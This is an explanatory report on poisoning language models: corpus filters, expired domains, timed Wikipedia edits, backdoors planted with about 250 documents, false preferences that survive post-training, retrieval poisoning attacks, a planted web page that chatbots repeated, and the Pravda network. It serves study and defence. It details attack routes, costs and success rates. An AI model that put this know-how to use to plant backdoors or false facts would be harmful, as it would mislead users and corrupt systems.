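Many developers start with Common Crawl, which downloads web pages and stores their code. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues report in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open corpus built for the Olmo models.

Suppose a food blog publishes a recipe for oat bars, and a visitor comments below it that Tarn Foods puts sawdust in its bars. Extraction software takes the readable text out of the page's code and drops menus and buttons. Simple rules discard pages that are too short, too repetitive or full of symbols. A language filter keeps English pages, a classifier removes pages that look badly written, and another program deletes duplicates. If the page passes every step, the recipe and the comment enter the corpus as one document, often with nothing to show where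 the post ends and the comment begins.

Like the filters for sentence pairs, these remove junk and do not check whether a claim is true.

### Expired addresses and timed edits

An attacker usually can't know which pages a developer will collect, but *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two situations in which an attacker can.

Some datasets are only lists of web addresses from which users download the files themselves, because copyright law or storage costs prevent the publisher from distributing them. If the owner of a listed domain stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and send different files to everyone who uses the list afterward. Researchers studied ten such datasets, which pair images with captions or names. In each, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of the images for about $60 a year. One dataset, COYO-700M,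 was vulnerable on the day of its release, because collecting it had taken nearly a year and some domains had already expired.

The team bought several expired domains and logged the requests that arrived, but returned only error messages. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. In a separate test, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of a dataset of 400 million and trained a model on it. The model misclassified a chosen picture in 60% of attempts. They also looked for signs of real attacks on two of the datasets and found none.

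These prices and success rates apply to image datasets. Common Crawl distributes the pages themselves, so a stored page stays the same when its domain expires. Someone who buys expired domains could still influence the next crawl, but Carlini and colleagues did not estimate what that would cost.

Wikipedia is a more direct route into text corpora. It forbids crawling of its live site and publishes complete copies instead. Copying of the English edition starts on the 1st and 20th of each month and takes nearly a day. The software works through the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so an attacker can use the previous copy to predict when the software will reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. A false sentence added just before then stays in the copy permanently, even if an editor deletes it from the live page ten minutes later.

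The researchers estimated from 18 months of Wikipedia's records, without making any edits themselves, that about 32% of reversions come more than an hour after the edit, and that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles. They call the estimate conservative, but it ignores the limits and bans that Wikipedia would impose on anyone editing at that rate. Of 35 editions in other languages, 22 were easier to poison than the English one. The median share of articles an attacker could poison was 8.2%, and the highest was 25.3%. Small editions are easier to poison mainly because copying them takes less time and is easier to predict. Models for these languages also tend to depend more on Wikipedia, and the editions with the fewest people to correct mistranslations may also be the easiest to poison on purpose.

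The share of a corpus this would affect depends on how much of the corpus comes from Wikipedia. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) combined the 6.5% figure for English Wikipedia with Wikipedia's 4.3% share of an earlier version of Dolma and concluded that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of that corpus. In Dolma 3, Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents. But 6.5% of English Wikipedia is still several hundred thousand articles, and for some attacks the number of documents matters more than their share.

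### What file hashes prevent and what they break

The publisher of a list of addresses can protect it by adding a hash of each file, made when the dataset was collected. The download program computes the hash again and discards any file that doesn't match. This stops the buyer of an expired domain from substituting any other file, because nobody can construct a different file with the same SHA-256 hash. After the researchers' warning, six datasets began to include such hashes, and the researchers added a checking option to the most popular download program.

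Hash checks also reject images with harmless changes. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues re-downloaded a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images. About 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded 62% of the surviving images, most of which website owners had probably just resized or saved in another format. Perceptual hashes tolerate such small changes, but an attacker can alter an image so that its perceptual hash stays the same.

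Like the forged recall notice, a page that was already false when the publisher collected it would pass every hash check.

The attack on Wikipedia depends on predicting when the software will copy an article. Copying articles in random order over 24 hours would make that time unpredictable. Editors take 2.5 hours on average to remove vandalism, so the researchers estimate that this change would protect 89.5% of articles from a single false edit. Wikipedia could also hold each copy for a day and apply corrections by trusted editors before releasing it. Common Crawl can't easily do the same because it has no editors to review changes and no trusted earlier version of most pages.

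### How 250 documents planted a backdoor

Researchers used to describe attacks on pretraining by the share of the corpus that the attacker controls. This made large models look safer, since 0.1% of a trillion tokens is a billion tokens of planted text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether attackers need to plant more text to poison a larger model.

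The researchers pretrained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in each corpus and trained three models for each combination, making 72 in all. Each poisoned document began with an extract from a real text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens, and was intended to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

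The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens in total. The table shows how small a share that is at the standard corpus size.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, a number that rises as text becomes harder to predict, and considered an increase of 50 after the trigger to be clear damage. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size, although the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

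One likely reason the number of planted documents matters more than their share of the training data is that larger models learn more from each example, which makes up for the extra clean text they are trained on. The trigger's rarity probably matters too. In the translation experiments, correct translations of a phrase competed with the false ones. A rare trigger hardly ever occurs in clean text, so adding a hundred billion clean tokens does little to teach the model a different response to it. If this explanation is right, an attacker who used a common name as a trigger would need more documents.

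The success of a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German also depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, even when their share varied from 0.1% to 5%. The same was true in fine-tuning, where increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives post-training, but further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. Gibberish is also a limited kind of corruption because readers can see that it is wrong. A program that stores a model's summaries would save an unreadable entry for every document containing the trigger, and the information would be missing, but anyone who opened the entry would notice the error.

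General degradation follows a different rule. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse models predicted clean text as the poisoned share of their training tokens, ε, increased. The relative rise in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ *C*ε^*a*

Here *C* and *a* are numbers that depend on the model and on how long it has trained. If *a* were 1, doubling the poisoned share would double the damage; if *a* were 2, the damage would quadruple. The researchers proved that simple, smooth models of learning generally give an exponent of 2, but the exponents they measured were not whole numbers. They suggest this is because language has many rare patterns, so a few unusual examples carry much of the information. In either case the damage depends on the poisoned share, so an attacker who wants to make a whole model worse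 has to plant more text as corpora grow.

### What survives later training

Most people use a model only after post-training, which could remove whatever an attacker planted. Zhang and colleagues tested this with models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters, each pretrained on 100 billion tokens. Poisoned text, written as conversations between a user and an assistant, made up 0.1% of the tokens. The researchers then post-trained the models as companies do, on examples of good answers and on pairs of better and worse answers.

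| Planted behaviour | Trigger needed? | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Persisted, for up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeating the text of its prompt, which may be confidential | Yes | Persisted, more strongly in larger models |
| Answering dangerous requests | Yes | No measurable loss of safety |
| Preferring a chosen product or a false fact | No | Persisted |

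The false preferences matter most for data integrity. The planted conversations covered 50 product comparisons and 50 factual comparisons, always with the attacker's answer. After post-training, a 7-billion-parameter model generated the claim that Texas is slightly smaller than California, when it is much larger, along with made-up areas for both states that matched the claim. Because this attack has no trigger, it can corrupt the answer to any query on the subject, including one from a program that collects geographical facts for a database.

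Zhang and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate, but only for the gibberish attack, so they did not find out how little text would make a false fact persist. The gibberish attack still worked when 0.001% of tokens were poisoned, the same share at which false articles made the medical models more harmful.

More complex behaviour seems to need more documents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a harmful action in models that operate a computer. When the attacker controlled 0.1% of the tokens, the backdoor survived three kinds of clean post-training and was stronger in larger models, up to the largest tested, which had 4 billion parameters. With 2,500 documents, ten times the number in Souly's result, the action appeared for only 1.4% of test prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. The lower-rate tests used a single training run, so the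 exact figure is uncertain, but 250 documents clearly isn't enough for every backdoor.

### Comments on other people's websites

These experiments put the poisoned text straight into the corpus, but a real attacker first has to get it through the crawler and the filters. Attackers can publish their own websites, as propaganda networks do, or post comments on existing sites. Graf and colleagues developed HALFLIFE, a method for estimating how many such comments would reach a corpus.

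The method multiplies the chances of passing each step. Graf's team took 181,857 pages from a recent crawl and looked for comment sections. In their own copies of those pages, they replaced real comments with planted questions and answers of about 37 words. They then ran the text extraction and filters used for Dolma 3. The table applies the resulting rates to an attacker who tries a million random pages.

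| Step | Share that passes | Pages left out of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| The page passes the simple rules | 28.8% | 7,040 |
| The page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 2,840 |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,340 |

The last three steps together let through 5.5% of the pages. The overall chance that an attempt gets a document into the corpus is therefore 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. To get 250 documents in, an attacker would need roughly 190,000 attempts, which automated commenting software could make.

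For some attackers the real number could be much lower. Most of the failures in the table are pages with no comment section, which an attacker can skip. About 4% of comments on the remaining pages reach the corpus, so around 6,300 posted comments would be enough. But posting them may be harder than the estimate assumes. In a larger count of pages with comment sections, only about 23% allowed comments without an account. The researchers didn't post anything on real websites, so the estimate leaves out moderators and most spam protection. It also relies on one public set of filters, and a company with stricter private filters might admit far fewer comments.

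A set of 250 comments is also not equivalent to the 250 documents in Souly's experiment. Those documents averaged 1,680 tokens, hundreds of them random, while a 37-word comment is a small part of the page around it. Nobody has shown that 250 short comments would plant a backdoor.

The same method ruled out advertising as a route. Common Crawl stores pages without running the scripts that fetch advertisements. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in the crawl.

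They also trained models on planted comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They tested how often each model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the attacker's choice than to the same sentence with the names swapped. A clean model with 1.3 billion parameters did so 52.5% of the time, compared with 71.5% for a model trained with 0.1% poisoned tokens. The next table shows how far models of that size moved towards the attacker's choice, before and after instruction tuning, the part of post-training that uses example questions and answers.

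| Poisoned share of tokens | Shift before instruction tuning | Shift after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 11.2 points | 2.3 points |
| 0.01% | 18.7 points | 3.3 points |
| 0.1% | 19.0 points | 2.6 points |

Instruction tuning removed most of the effect. The remainder could be partly chance, because the test used only 20 questions for each of three pairs of companies. The comments were labelled as conversations between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily recognise. When the researchers removed the labels so that the comments looked like ordinary writing, the shift was 18.2 points before tuning and slightly negative afterwards.

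This lasting effect is much weaker than the one Zhang and colleagues found at the same poisoning rate. Their largest model was about five times the size of Graf's, and they used different training data and many more comparisons, so it is hard to tell which difference matters. Zhang and colleagues found a clear effect of model size only for the repetition of prompts. In Graf's experiments, larger models lost more of the planted preference during tuning, while in Hu's they kept more of the backdoor. This may be because a preference about two well-known companies competes with everything else about them in the training data, whereas a backdoor has little competition, but none of the teams tested this explanation.

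### Rewritten corpora

Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in better English before training on them. This rewriting also changes which kinds of poison survive. Graf and colleagues planted four kinds in pages that had passed the filters, then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| Planted material | Share of documents in which it survived |
|---|---|
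| A trigger followed by random characters | 1.2% |
| A trigger followed by a word-for-word repetition of the question | 1.0% |
| A trigger attached to a dangerous request and answer | 6.7% |
| A claim that one company or product is better than another | 65.3% |

The rewriting model treats random characters as damage and removes them, but a claim is part of the meaning, which a good rewrite is supposed to preserve. For the dangerous requests, the answers survived in 70% of documents, but the trigger usually disappeared.

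Souly's result came from gibberish documents, which rewriting mostly removes. If only 1.2% of them survive, an attacker would need about 21,000 in the corpus before rewriting to have 250 afterwards. By the HALFLIFE estimate, that would take some 16 million attempts at random pages. The 250-document result therefore may not carry over to a rewritten corpus. It still applies to an unrewritten corpus, and to one that contains the original pages alongside the rewritten ones.

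Planted claims survive rewriting much better, but there is no evidence that 250 of them are enough to change what a finished chatbot says. The experiments that produced lasting false beliefs planted 0.1% of all tokens, which would be 100 million tokens in a corpus of 100 billion. No experiment has yet combined a few hundred planted claims, a rewritten corpus and full post-training.

Rewriting could also make a surviving claim more convincing, since it may turn a careless comment about sawdust in oat bars into a neat, neutral sentence in the middle of an article.

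### Filtering by source

Graf and colleagues suggest that extraction software should separate comments from the rest of a page and either delete them or filter them more strictly. They did not measure how well this works. It looks practical because about 85% of pages with comment sections run on WordPress, the most common publishing system, so a program that recognises its page layout would cover most of the problem. Deleting all comments would also remove readers' useful corrections and explanations. On discussion forums, users' posts are the main content, so a stricter filter is a better choice there than deletion.

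A developer could also filter by provenance, for example by giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, or by comparing two crawls of the same page and flagging text that appeared in between. The second check would catch the comment about sawdust if the recipe was already in an earlier crawl, but it would also flag every honest comment written between the crawls. Such rules could remove too much data in languages with little text online, where a small number of planted comments also makes up a larger share of the total.

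If the attacker needs only a fixed number of documents, a filter has to catch nearly everything. If 2,500 gibberish documents reach the filter and it removes 90% of them, 250 remain, which is the number that worked in Souly's experiment. Hu and colleagues add that poison written as ordinary prose is hard for a filter to recognise. Filtering still makes the attack harder, since the attacker has to plant ten times as much text and risk being noticed.

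Provenance records make it easier to repair a corpus, as they do with a knowledge graph, especially if they mark which passages were comments. But deleting planted text from the corpus does not change a model already trained on it, so the developer may have to retrain the model.

### Rewriting as a defence

In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) tested rewriting as a deliberate defence against five kinds of backdoor attack on four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They compared plain paraphrasing with their own method, which also gives the rewriting model several harmless texts on a similar subject as examples to follow. They also tested both methods against poison without a trigger, which teaches a model to comply with dangerous requests in general.

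| Treatment of the training data | Average success of backdoor attacks | Dangerous requests answered after poisoning without a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 57–76% |
| Plain paraphrase | 41.0% | 58–73% |
| Rewriting with harmless examples | 30.7% | 26–35% |

Paraphrasing weakened the backdoors because it often changed or removed the trigger. It did little against poison without a trigger, and two of the four models became no safer. This matches Graf's finding that rewriting removes odd strings but keeps the meaning. The harmless examples helped because they steered the rewriting model away from dangerous content.

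Rewriting models would probably help less against false facts than against dangerous requests. A request for instructions to build a weapon looks dangerous to a rewriting model, but the statement that Texas is smaller than California looks like any other sentence about geography. To correct it, the model would have to check it against a reliable source, and no such source is readily available for most claims on the web.

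Halloran and Bhatt rewrote small sets of fine-tuning data. In one of their tests, the defence increased the total time for rewriting, training and testing by 38.5%, from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes. Neither this figure nor the success rates apply directly to a pretraining corpus, for which a language model might have to write trillions of tokens. The rewritten data did not reduce the models' average scores on seven standard tests. This is encouraging for developers who already rewrite their corpora for quality, because they could add a safety instruction with little extra computation.

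Some poison survives both filtering and paraphrasing of the training data, as Draganov, Dur and colleagues showed in *Phantom Transfer* (2026).

Developers therefore also need to know what gets through their whole training process. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own corpora at several poisoning rates and check the finished model for them. For example, a company could plant a meaningless phrase with a meaningless response in 250, 2,500 and 25,000 documents and see which versions survive filtering, rewriting and post-training. This would provide evidence from full-sized commercial models, which outside researchers can't afford to train.

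## False documents in the collections that chatbots search

An attacker can make a chatbot give a false answer without adding to its training data. If the chatbot uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a false document can take effect as soon as it enters the collection that the chatbot searches. The attack may need only a handful of such documents, compared with the 250 needed in the pretraining experiments.

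### How the software picks passages

Before anyone asks a question, software cuts the documents into short passages. An encoder then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question arrives, the system makes an embedding of it too and scores every passage by its similarity to the question. It puts the few highest-scoring passages into a prompt with the question, and a language model writes an answer from them.

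One common score is the dot product, which multiplies the numbers at each position and adds the results. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers with no obvious meaning, but suppose there were only two, the first measuring how much a text is about Tarn Foods and the second how much it is about recalls. The question "What has Tarn Foods recalled?" might then have the embedding (2, 2).

| Passage | Embedding | Score |
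|---|---|---|
| The real recall notice | (2, 1) | 2 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 6 |
| A job advertisement from Tarn Foods | (2, 0) | 4 |
| A rival's recall notice | (0, 2) | 4 |
| A gardening tip | (0, 0) | 0 |
| A planted page that repeats the question and answers "oat cakes" | (2, 2) | 8 |

A planted page can rank first because the search score measures only how closely a text matches the question, and a false text can match as closely as a true one.

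### Two conditions for a planted text

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes two conditions that a planted text must meet. The system must select the text for the target question (the retrieval condition), and the text must then lead the model to the attacker's answer (the generation condition).

A text that consists only of the question is easy to retrieve but contains no answer, while a well-written false statement may not resemble the question closely enough to be retrieved. Zou and colleagues put the question in front of a false statement of about 30 words. They tested the two parts separately on Natural Questions (NQ), a standard set of questions with a collection of Wikipedia passages.

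| Planted text | Share of retrieved passages that were planted | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| The false statement alone | 48% | 69% |
| Both | 96% | 97% |

### Five texts among millions

The full experiment used three collections and 100 factual questions for each. GPT-4 generated a wrong answer to each question and five texts that supported it. The system retrieved five passages per question. The attacker could not see the collection, query the chatbot or examine the retriever. Zou and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and several versions of Llama 2.

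| Collection | Passages | Correct answers before the attack (PaLM 2) | Attack success, PaLM 2 | Range over eight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 2.7 million | 70% | 97% | 88–97% |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | 5.2 million | 80% | 99% | 93–99% |
| MS-MARCO (web pages) | 8.8 million | 83% | 91% | 89–96% |

An attacker who knew the retriever's internal values did about equally well. The planted texts changed none of the answers to 1,000 other questions.

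The scoring program slightly overstated the attack's success because it counted any output that contained the false answer. In one counted case, GPT-4 said the false answer was true in an alternate universe, then gave the right one. When people judged the answers instead, the attack's success rate against GPT-4 on NQ fell from 97% to 92%.

Five texts are about 0.0002% of the NQ collection, but the model reads only five passages. Suppose a collection has a million passages, only two of which report the Tarn Foods recall, and an attacker adds three false passages about it. If the system retrieves all five, 60% of what the model reads is false. Adding another million passages about gardening halves the attacker's share of the collection but leaves the 60% unchanged. Adding true reports of the recall can lower that percentage, because they may be retrieved in place of the false ones.

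Zou's team measured how the success rate depended on this share by fixing the number of planted texts among the five retrieved from NQ.

| Planted texts among the five | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 48% | 76% | 84% | 90% | 100% |

Even when only one of five passages was false, the chatbot gave the false answer almost half the time. Many of the other four passages were probably on the right subject but did not contain the answer.

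### Hiding true evidence and planting false evidence

An attacker can also stop a system from retrieving a true document. *Fact-Saboteurs*, the 2022 paper on automatic fact-checkers, distinguishes between attacks that hide true evidence and those that plant false evidence. The fact-checkers it tests search for relevant Wikipedia pages, pick five sentences and label a claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. The claims came from FEVER, a dataset of more than 185,000.

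To hide evidence, the attack program rewrote the relevant sentence to omit the detail needed to judge the claim, or disguised that detail with altered characters. The verdict was then usually "not enough information". This kind of attack is hard to recognise as disinformation because every remaining sentence could still be true. But the attacker has to replace the original text, and few outsiders can do that on a newspaper's or government's website.

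Planting only requires adding text. Planted text could sway the fact-checker towards a false claim even when the true evidence was still in the collection, but it rarely overturned the verdict on a true claim. *Fact-Saboteurs* gives real examples of both kinds of edit from Wikipedia. Some people deleted political scandals, and someone changed the description of a medical procedure from "controversial" to "well documented and studied".

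Zou and colleagues later tested PoisonedRAG on 100 FEVER claims, using a language model as the fact-checker. The model returned the attacker's chosen verdict 97% of the time.

### Newer models and fuller collections

Later tests found lower success rates. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, repeated PoisonedRAG with GPT-4o-mini because PaLM 2 was no longer available, and got a 62% success rate on NQ. They think the change of language model explains most of the gap.

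They also expanded each collection with a medium or large number of extra passages containing the correct answer. In the original NQ, searches for most questions return only one correct passage. The table compares PoisonedRAG with CorruptRAG, an attack from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) designed to work with one planted text per question.

| Collection | Attack | Original | Medium expansion | Large expansion |
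|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | PoisonedRAG | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| NQ | CorruptRAG | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| HotpotQA | PoisonedRAG | 81% | 20% | 5% |
| HotpotQA | CorruptRAG | 99% | 47% | 12% |
| MS-MARCO | PoisonedRAG | 81% | 30% | 8% |
| MS-MARCO | CorruptRAG | 96% | 66% | 44% |

The 90% figure from 2024 is therefore a fair estimate for subjects that the collection barely covers, but much too high for subjects that it covers well.

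How a company prepares its documents also affects whether an attack works. According to *Confundo* (2026), earlier attacks work less well when a real system splits a long document, because the part that matches the question and the part with the false answer may end up in different passages. *Confundo* trains a model to write planted texts that still work after being split. In a conversation, the system may also reword a question to include what the user said earlier, and Zhang and colleagues found that this made planted texts harder to retrieve.

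Newer models resist some attacks but not all. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) tried 15 attacks on five models. They worked in 46.7% of cases on GPT-5.3, 60% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 93.3% on Llama 4. The gap between GPT-5.3 and Claude is only two cases and could be chance. Zhang's team had earlier tested ten models and found the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet clearly the most resistant.

In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) tested an attack that uses a single document to name the correct answer, deny it and give a reason to prefer the false one. They compared it with four other single-document attacks on eight models. The denial contributed more to the attack's success than any other part they tested. The attacks also lost effectiveness at different rates across groups of models, so a model that withstands PoisonedRAG may still be vulnerable to another attack.

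### One web page and a hot-dog championship

*Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (2026) points out that chatbots that search the live web retrieve texts that rank high in the search results. Getting a text to rank high takes very little work when nobody has written about the question.

In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a page on his own website ranking technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that does not exist. Futurism's *It's Comically Easy to Trick ChatGPT Into Saying Things About People* reports that ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the AI Overviews shown above Google's search results were repeating the ranking within 24 hours. Anthropic's Claude did not. Some answers mentioned that the page might be a joke, until Germain added a line saying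 that it was not satire.

The page had no competition because the chatbots' training data contained nothing on the subject. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's record of searches for it was a flat line. The bixonimania experiment worked for the same reason, since no real paper discussed the invented disease.

Answers to more ordinary questions can have the same weakness. According to Futurism, the search consultant Harpreet Chatha showed that Google's AI results for the best hair transplant clinics in Turkey drew on press releases that somebody had paid to distribute. Readers may not check the sources, because people are 58% less likely to click on a link when an AI Overview appears above it.

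Google responded to the BBC's report by extending its spam rules to attempts to manipulate AI answers, according to 24 Канал's *AI-чатботы легко обмануть*. Google can now demote offending sites or remove them from its results. *Google AI Spam Policy* (Corbeels, 2026) dates the change to May 2026. Researchers still got other invented facts into the answers afterwards. *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) cites work from Cornell Tech on why such manipulation is difficult to stop at its source.

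Criminals also seem to have used this method. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, September 2026) reported FBI allegations that an Oregon man and a partner took $1.3 million from dozens of women. Manipulated AI Overviews allegedly helped convince the women that he was a professional American football player.

Germain's test covered one topic. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) describes a larger test with ten invented topics, including products, places and foods. For each topic, researchers published one post each on YouTube and two Chinese sites, Sohu and CSDN. They then asked ten AI search services three questions about each topic every day for a week. Of the 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited a planted post and 28.8% repeated one of its invented details. The posts on nine of the ten topics affected at least one answer, most of them by the second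 day. The posts on the tenth failed because the services misread its made-up name.

Doubao, Perplexity and Yuanbao cited the posts most, and DeepSeek never did. Results may be weaker on the English-language web. Southern (2026) reports in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* that four English-web tools picked up one invented concept, but that attempts with other topics mostly failed.

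To mislead real users, an attacker needs people to ask the unusual question that the false document answers. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) tests two ways to get them to ask it. One is to invent a term, publish a definition and spread the term on social media, so that curious people look it up. The other is to attach a false detail to a real event, such as the claim that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow are always red. Both resemble advertising a drug under a name with one look-alike letter, because the attacker chooses the words people will search for.

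A single planted page has less effect on well-covered subjects. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), an overview of assistants that run many searches and write a report, explains that newer assistants follow up and compare sources, which often dilutes the page's influence. The attack becomes much more effective if the attacker can get a coordinated result into every search the assistant makes. This requires publishing many pages, as state propaganda networks do.

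### Filters for retrieved text

A filter can check each passage before the model reads it. The simplest kind removes text with unusually high perplexity, but a language model writes the planted texts, and they are as fluent as real ones. In Zhang's tests on the Natural Questions dataset, a perplexity filter lowered the PoisonedRAG attack's success rate only from 62% to 60%.

Many published filters have scored far better, but *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) found that the test data often made the task too easy. PoisonedRAG's software puts the exact target question at the start of every planted text, and hardly any genuine passage contains it. At least eight of 21 published evaluations used such texts, and five more used planted texts that stood out for their length or repetition.

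Kumar and Sahaym deleted the question from PoisonedRAG's texts and changed nothing else. In their set-up, the retriever still found 93% of the texts. Zou's retriever had found only about half, so the effect of the deletion on retrieval probably depends on the retriever and on how many passages it returns. RAGuard, a filter that checks a passage's fluency and its similarity to the question, missed 19% of the planted texts when they included the question and 76% when they didn't. A perplexity filter missed all of them in both cases.

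The number of false passages a filter misses means little without the number of clean passages it wrongly removes. Twelve of the 21 evaluations did not report the second number for the setting they recommend. TrustRAG, which first removes passages that cluster together too closely, did best in Zhang's comparison, lowering PoisonedRAG's success on NQ to 5% and raising correct answers from 27% to 68%. But against an attack that had no effect anyway, it reduced correct answers from 99% to 82%. Kumar and Sahaym found that its clustering step wrongly removed 24% of clean passages on average, or about one in every five retrieved. If that passage is the only one with the right answer, the filter itself can prevent the chatbot from answering correctly.

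The clustering step was also easy to get around. It caught all the planted medical texts at first, but missed 83% of them after the researchers padded them to normal length with shuffled words.

Removing duplicates is even less effective against fluently written false documents. Zou and colleagues deleted every text whose hash matched another's, but the attack's success rate did not change, because GPT-4 had worded each false text differently.

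### More passages and better sources

If the attacker plants five texts and the system retrieves 50 passages, 90% of those passages are clean. Zou's team tried this on HotpotQA, and the attack still worked 41% of the time. Retrieving more passages also increases the computation needed for every answer, and the attacker can respond by planting more texts.

Zhang and colleagues explain why retrieving more passages helps so little. In the original NQ collection, most of the additional passages were irrelevant, so they lowered the attacker's share without giving the model the right answer. In the expanded collections, the additional passages included correct ones, and most attacks got no stronger even though the system also retrieved more planted texts. A company that runs a chatbot on its own documents would therefore gain more from adding good material on sensitive subjects than from raising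 the retrieval limit. Another option is to have the model answer from each passage separately and combine the answers, which halved PoisonedRAG's success rate on NQ to 31%.

There is little good evidence on how well it works to rank documents by source, such as by giving a food regulator's recall page more weight than an anonymous blog. Kumar and Sahaym tested a score for each source's past reliability but drew no conclusion about detection from it, because in their data the source alone was enough to identify the planted documents. A real attacker could use a respected site that anyone can edit, or imitate one. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) includes attacks with fake signs of authority, and others in which one attacker makes an institution, a news site and a forum appear to agree by controlling all three.

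Source ranking also does not help when only one source exists, so the hot-dog page would have come first under any ranking. A search service could instead tell the user that a claim rests on a single personal website, or decline to answer.

### Tracing a bad answer

When a user reports a wrong answer, the system's owner can look for the document behind it if the system logged the passages it retrieved. A simple method is to remove one passage at a time and ask the question again. This finds a single planted text, but if five planted texts agree, removing any one of them may not change the answer. More advanced tools estimate how much each passage contributed to the answer. *AttnTrace* (2025) does this for both false facts and prompt injections, and *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) works at the level of single tokens.

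Some published results for tracing have the same flaw as those for filters. Kumar and Sahaym examined the test data of RAGOrigin, a tracing tool. They found the target question in all 500 planted texts and in none of the 9,500 clean ones, so a program that only searched for the question would have scored perfectly.

Once the owner has found a planted document, the repair is much easier than for a poisoned model, because deleting the document and any others that support it corrects later answers without retraining. Answers already saved stay wrong until the owner uses the log to find and replace them.

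## The Pravda network and the sources that chatbots cite

One journalist's page about hot dogs was enough to mislead several chatbots. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, publishes millions of articles, and many researchers suspect that they are meant more for chatbots than for people. Results vary widely across studies of how often chatbots repeat or cite such material, largely because the studies used different questions and measures.

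### Millions of articles and few readers

The Pravda network has about 150 sites aimed at 49 countries, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, which summarises research by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. The network started in April 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Its sites copy material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and do no original reporting. NewsGuard found at least 207 provably false claims on them. Viginum, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, exposed the network in February 2024 and called it Portal Kombat.

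In 2024 the sites published about 3.6 million articles, or nearly 10,000 a day. They seem to have few human readers. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, recalls in *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* that it found the sites very hard for people to use and concluded that they were probably meant for machines. It had set out this theory in February 2025, using the term "LLM grooming" for mass-producing false stories online to manipulate large language models. The stories could reach a chatbot through a crawler that collects them for a training corpus, or through the chatbot's search tool when somebody asks a question.

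The network's volume, copying and poor design are facts, but its purpose is inferred from them. EUvsDisinfo, an EU project against disinformation, nevertheless states the purpose as fact. The closest to direct evidence is a January 2025 talk by John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow. He told Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". But none of the studies described here cites a plan or an order from the network's operators.

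The same sites could have been built for other reasons. Copying articles by machine is cheap, and publishing a huge number of them might help the sites rank higher in ordinary search results or impress whoever pays for them. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) note that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

### Five audits

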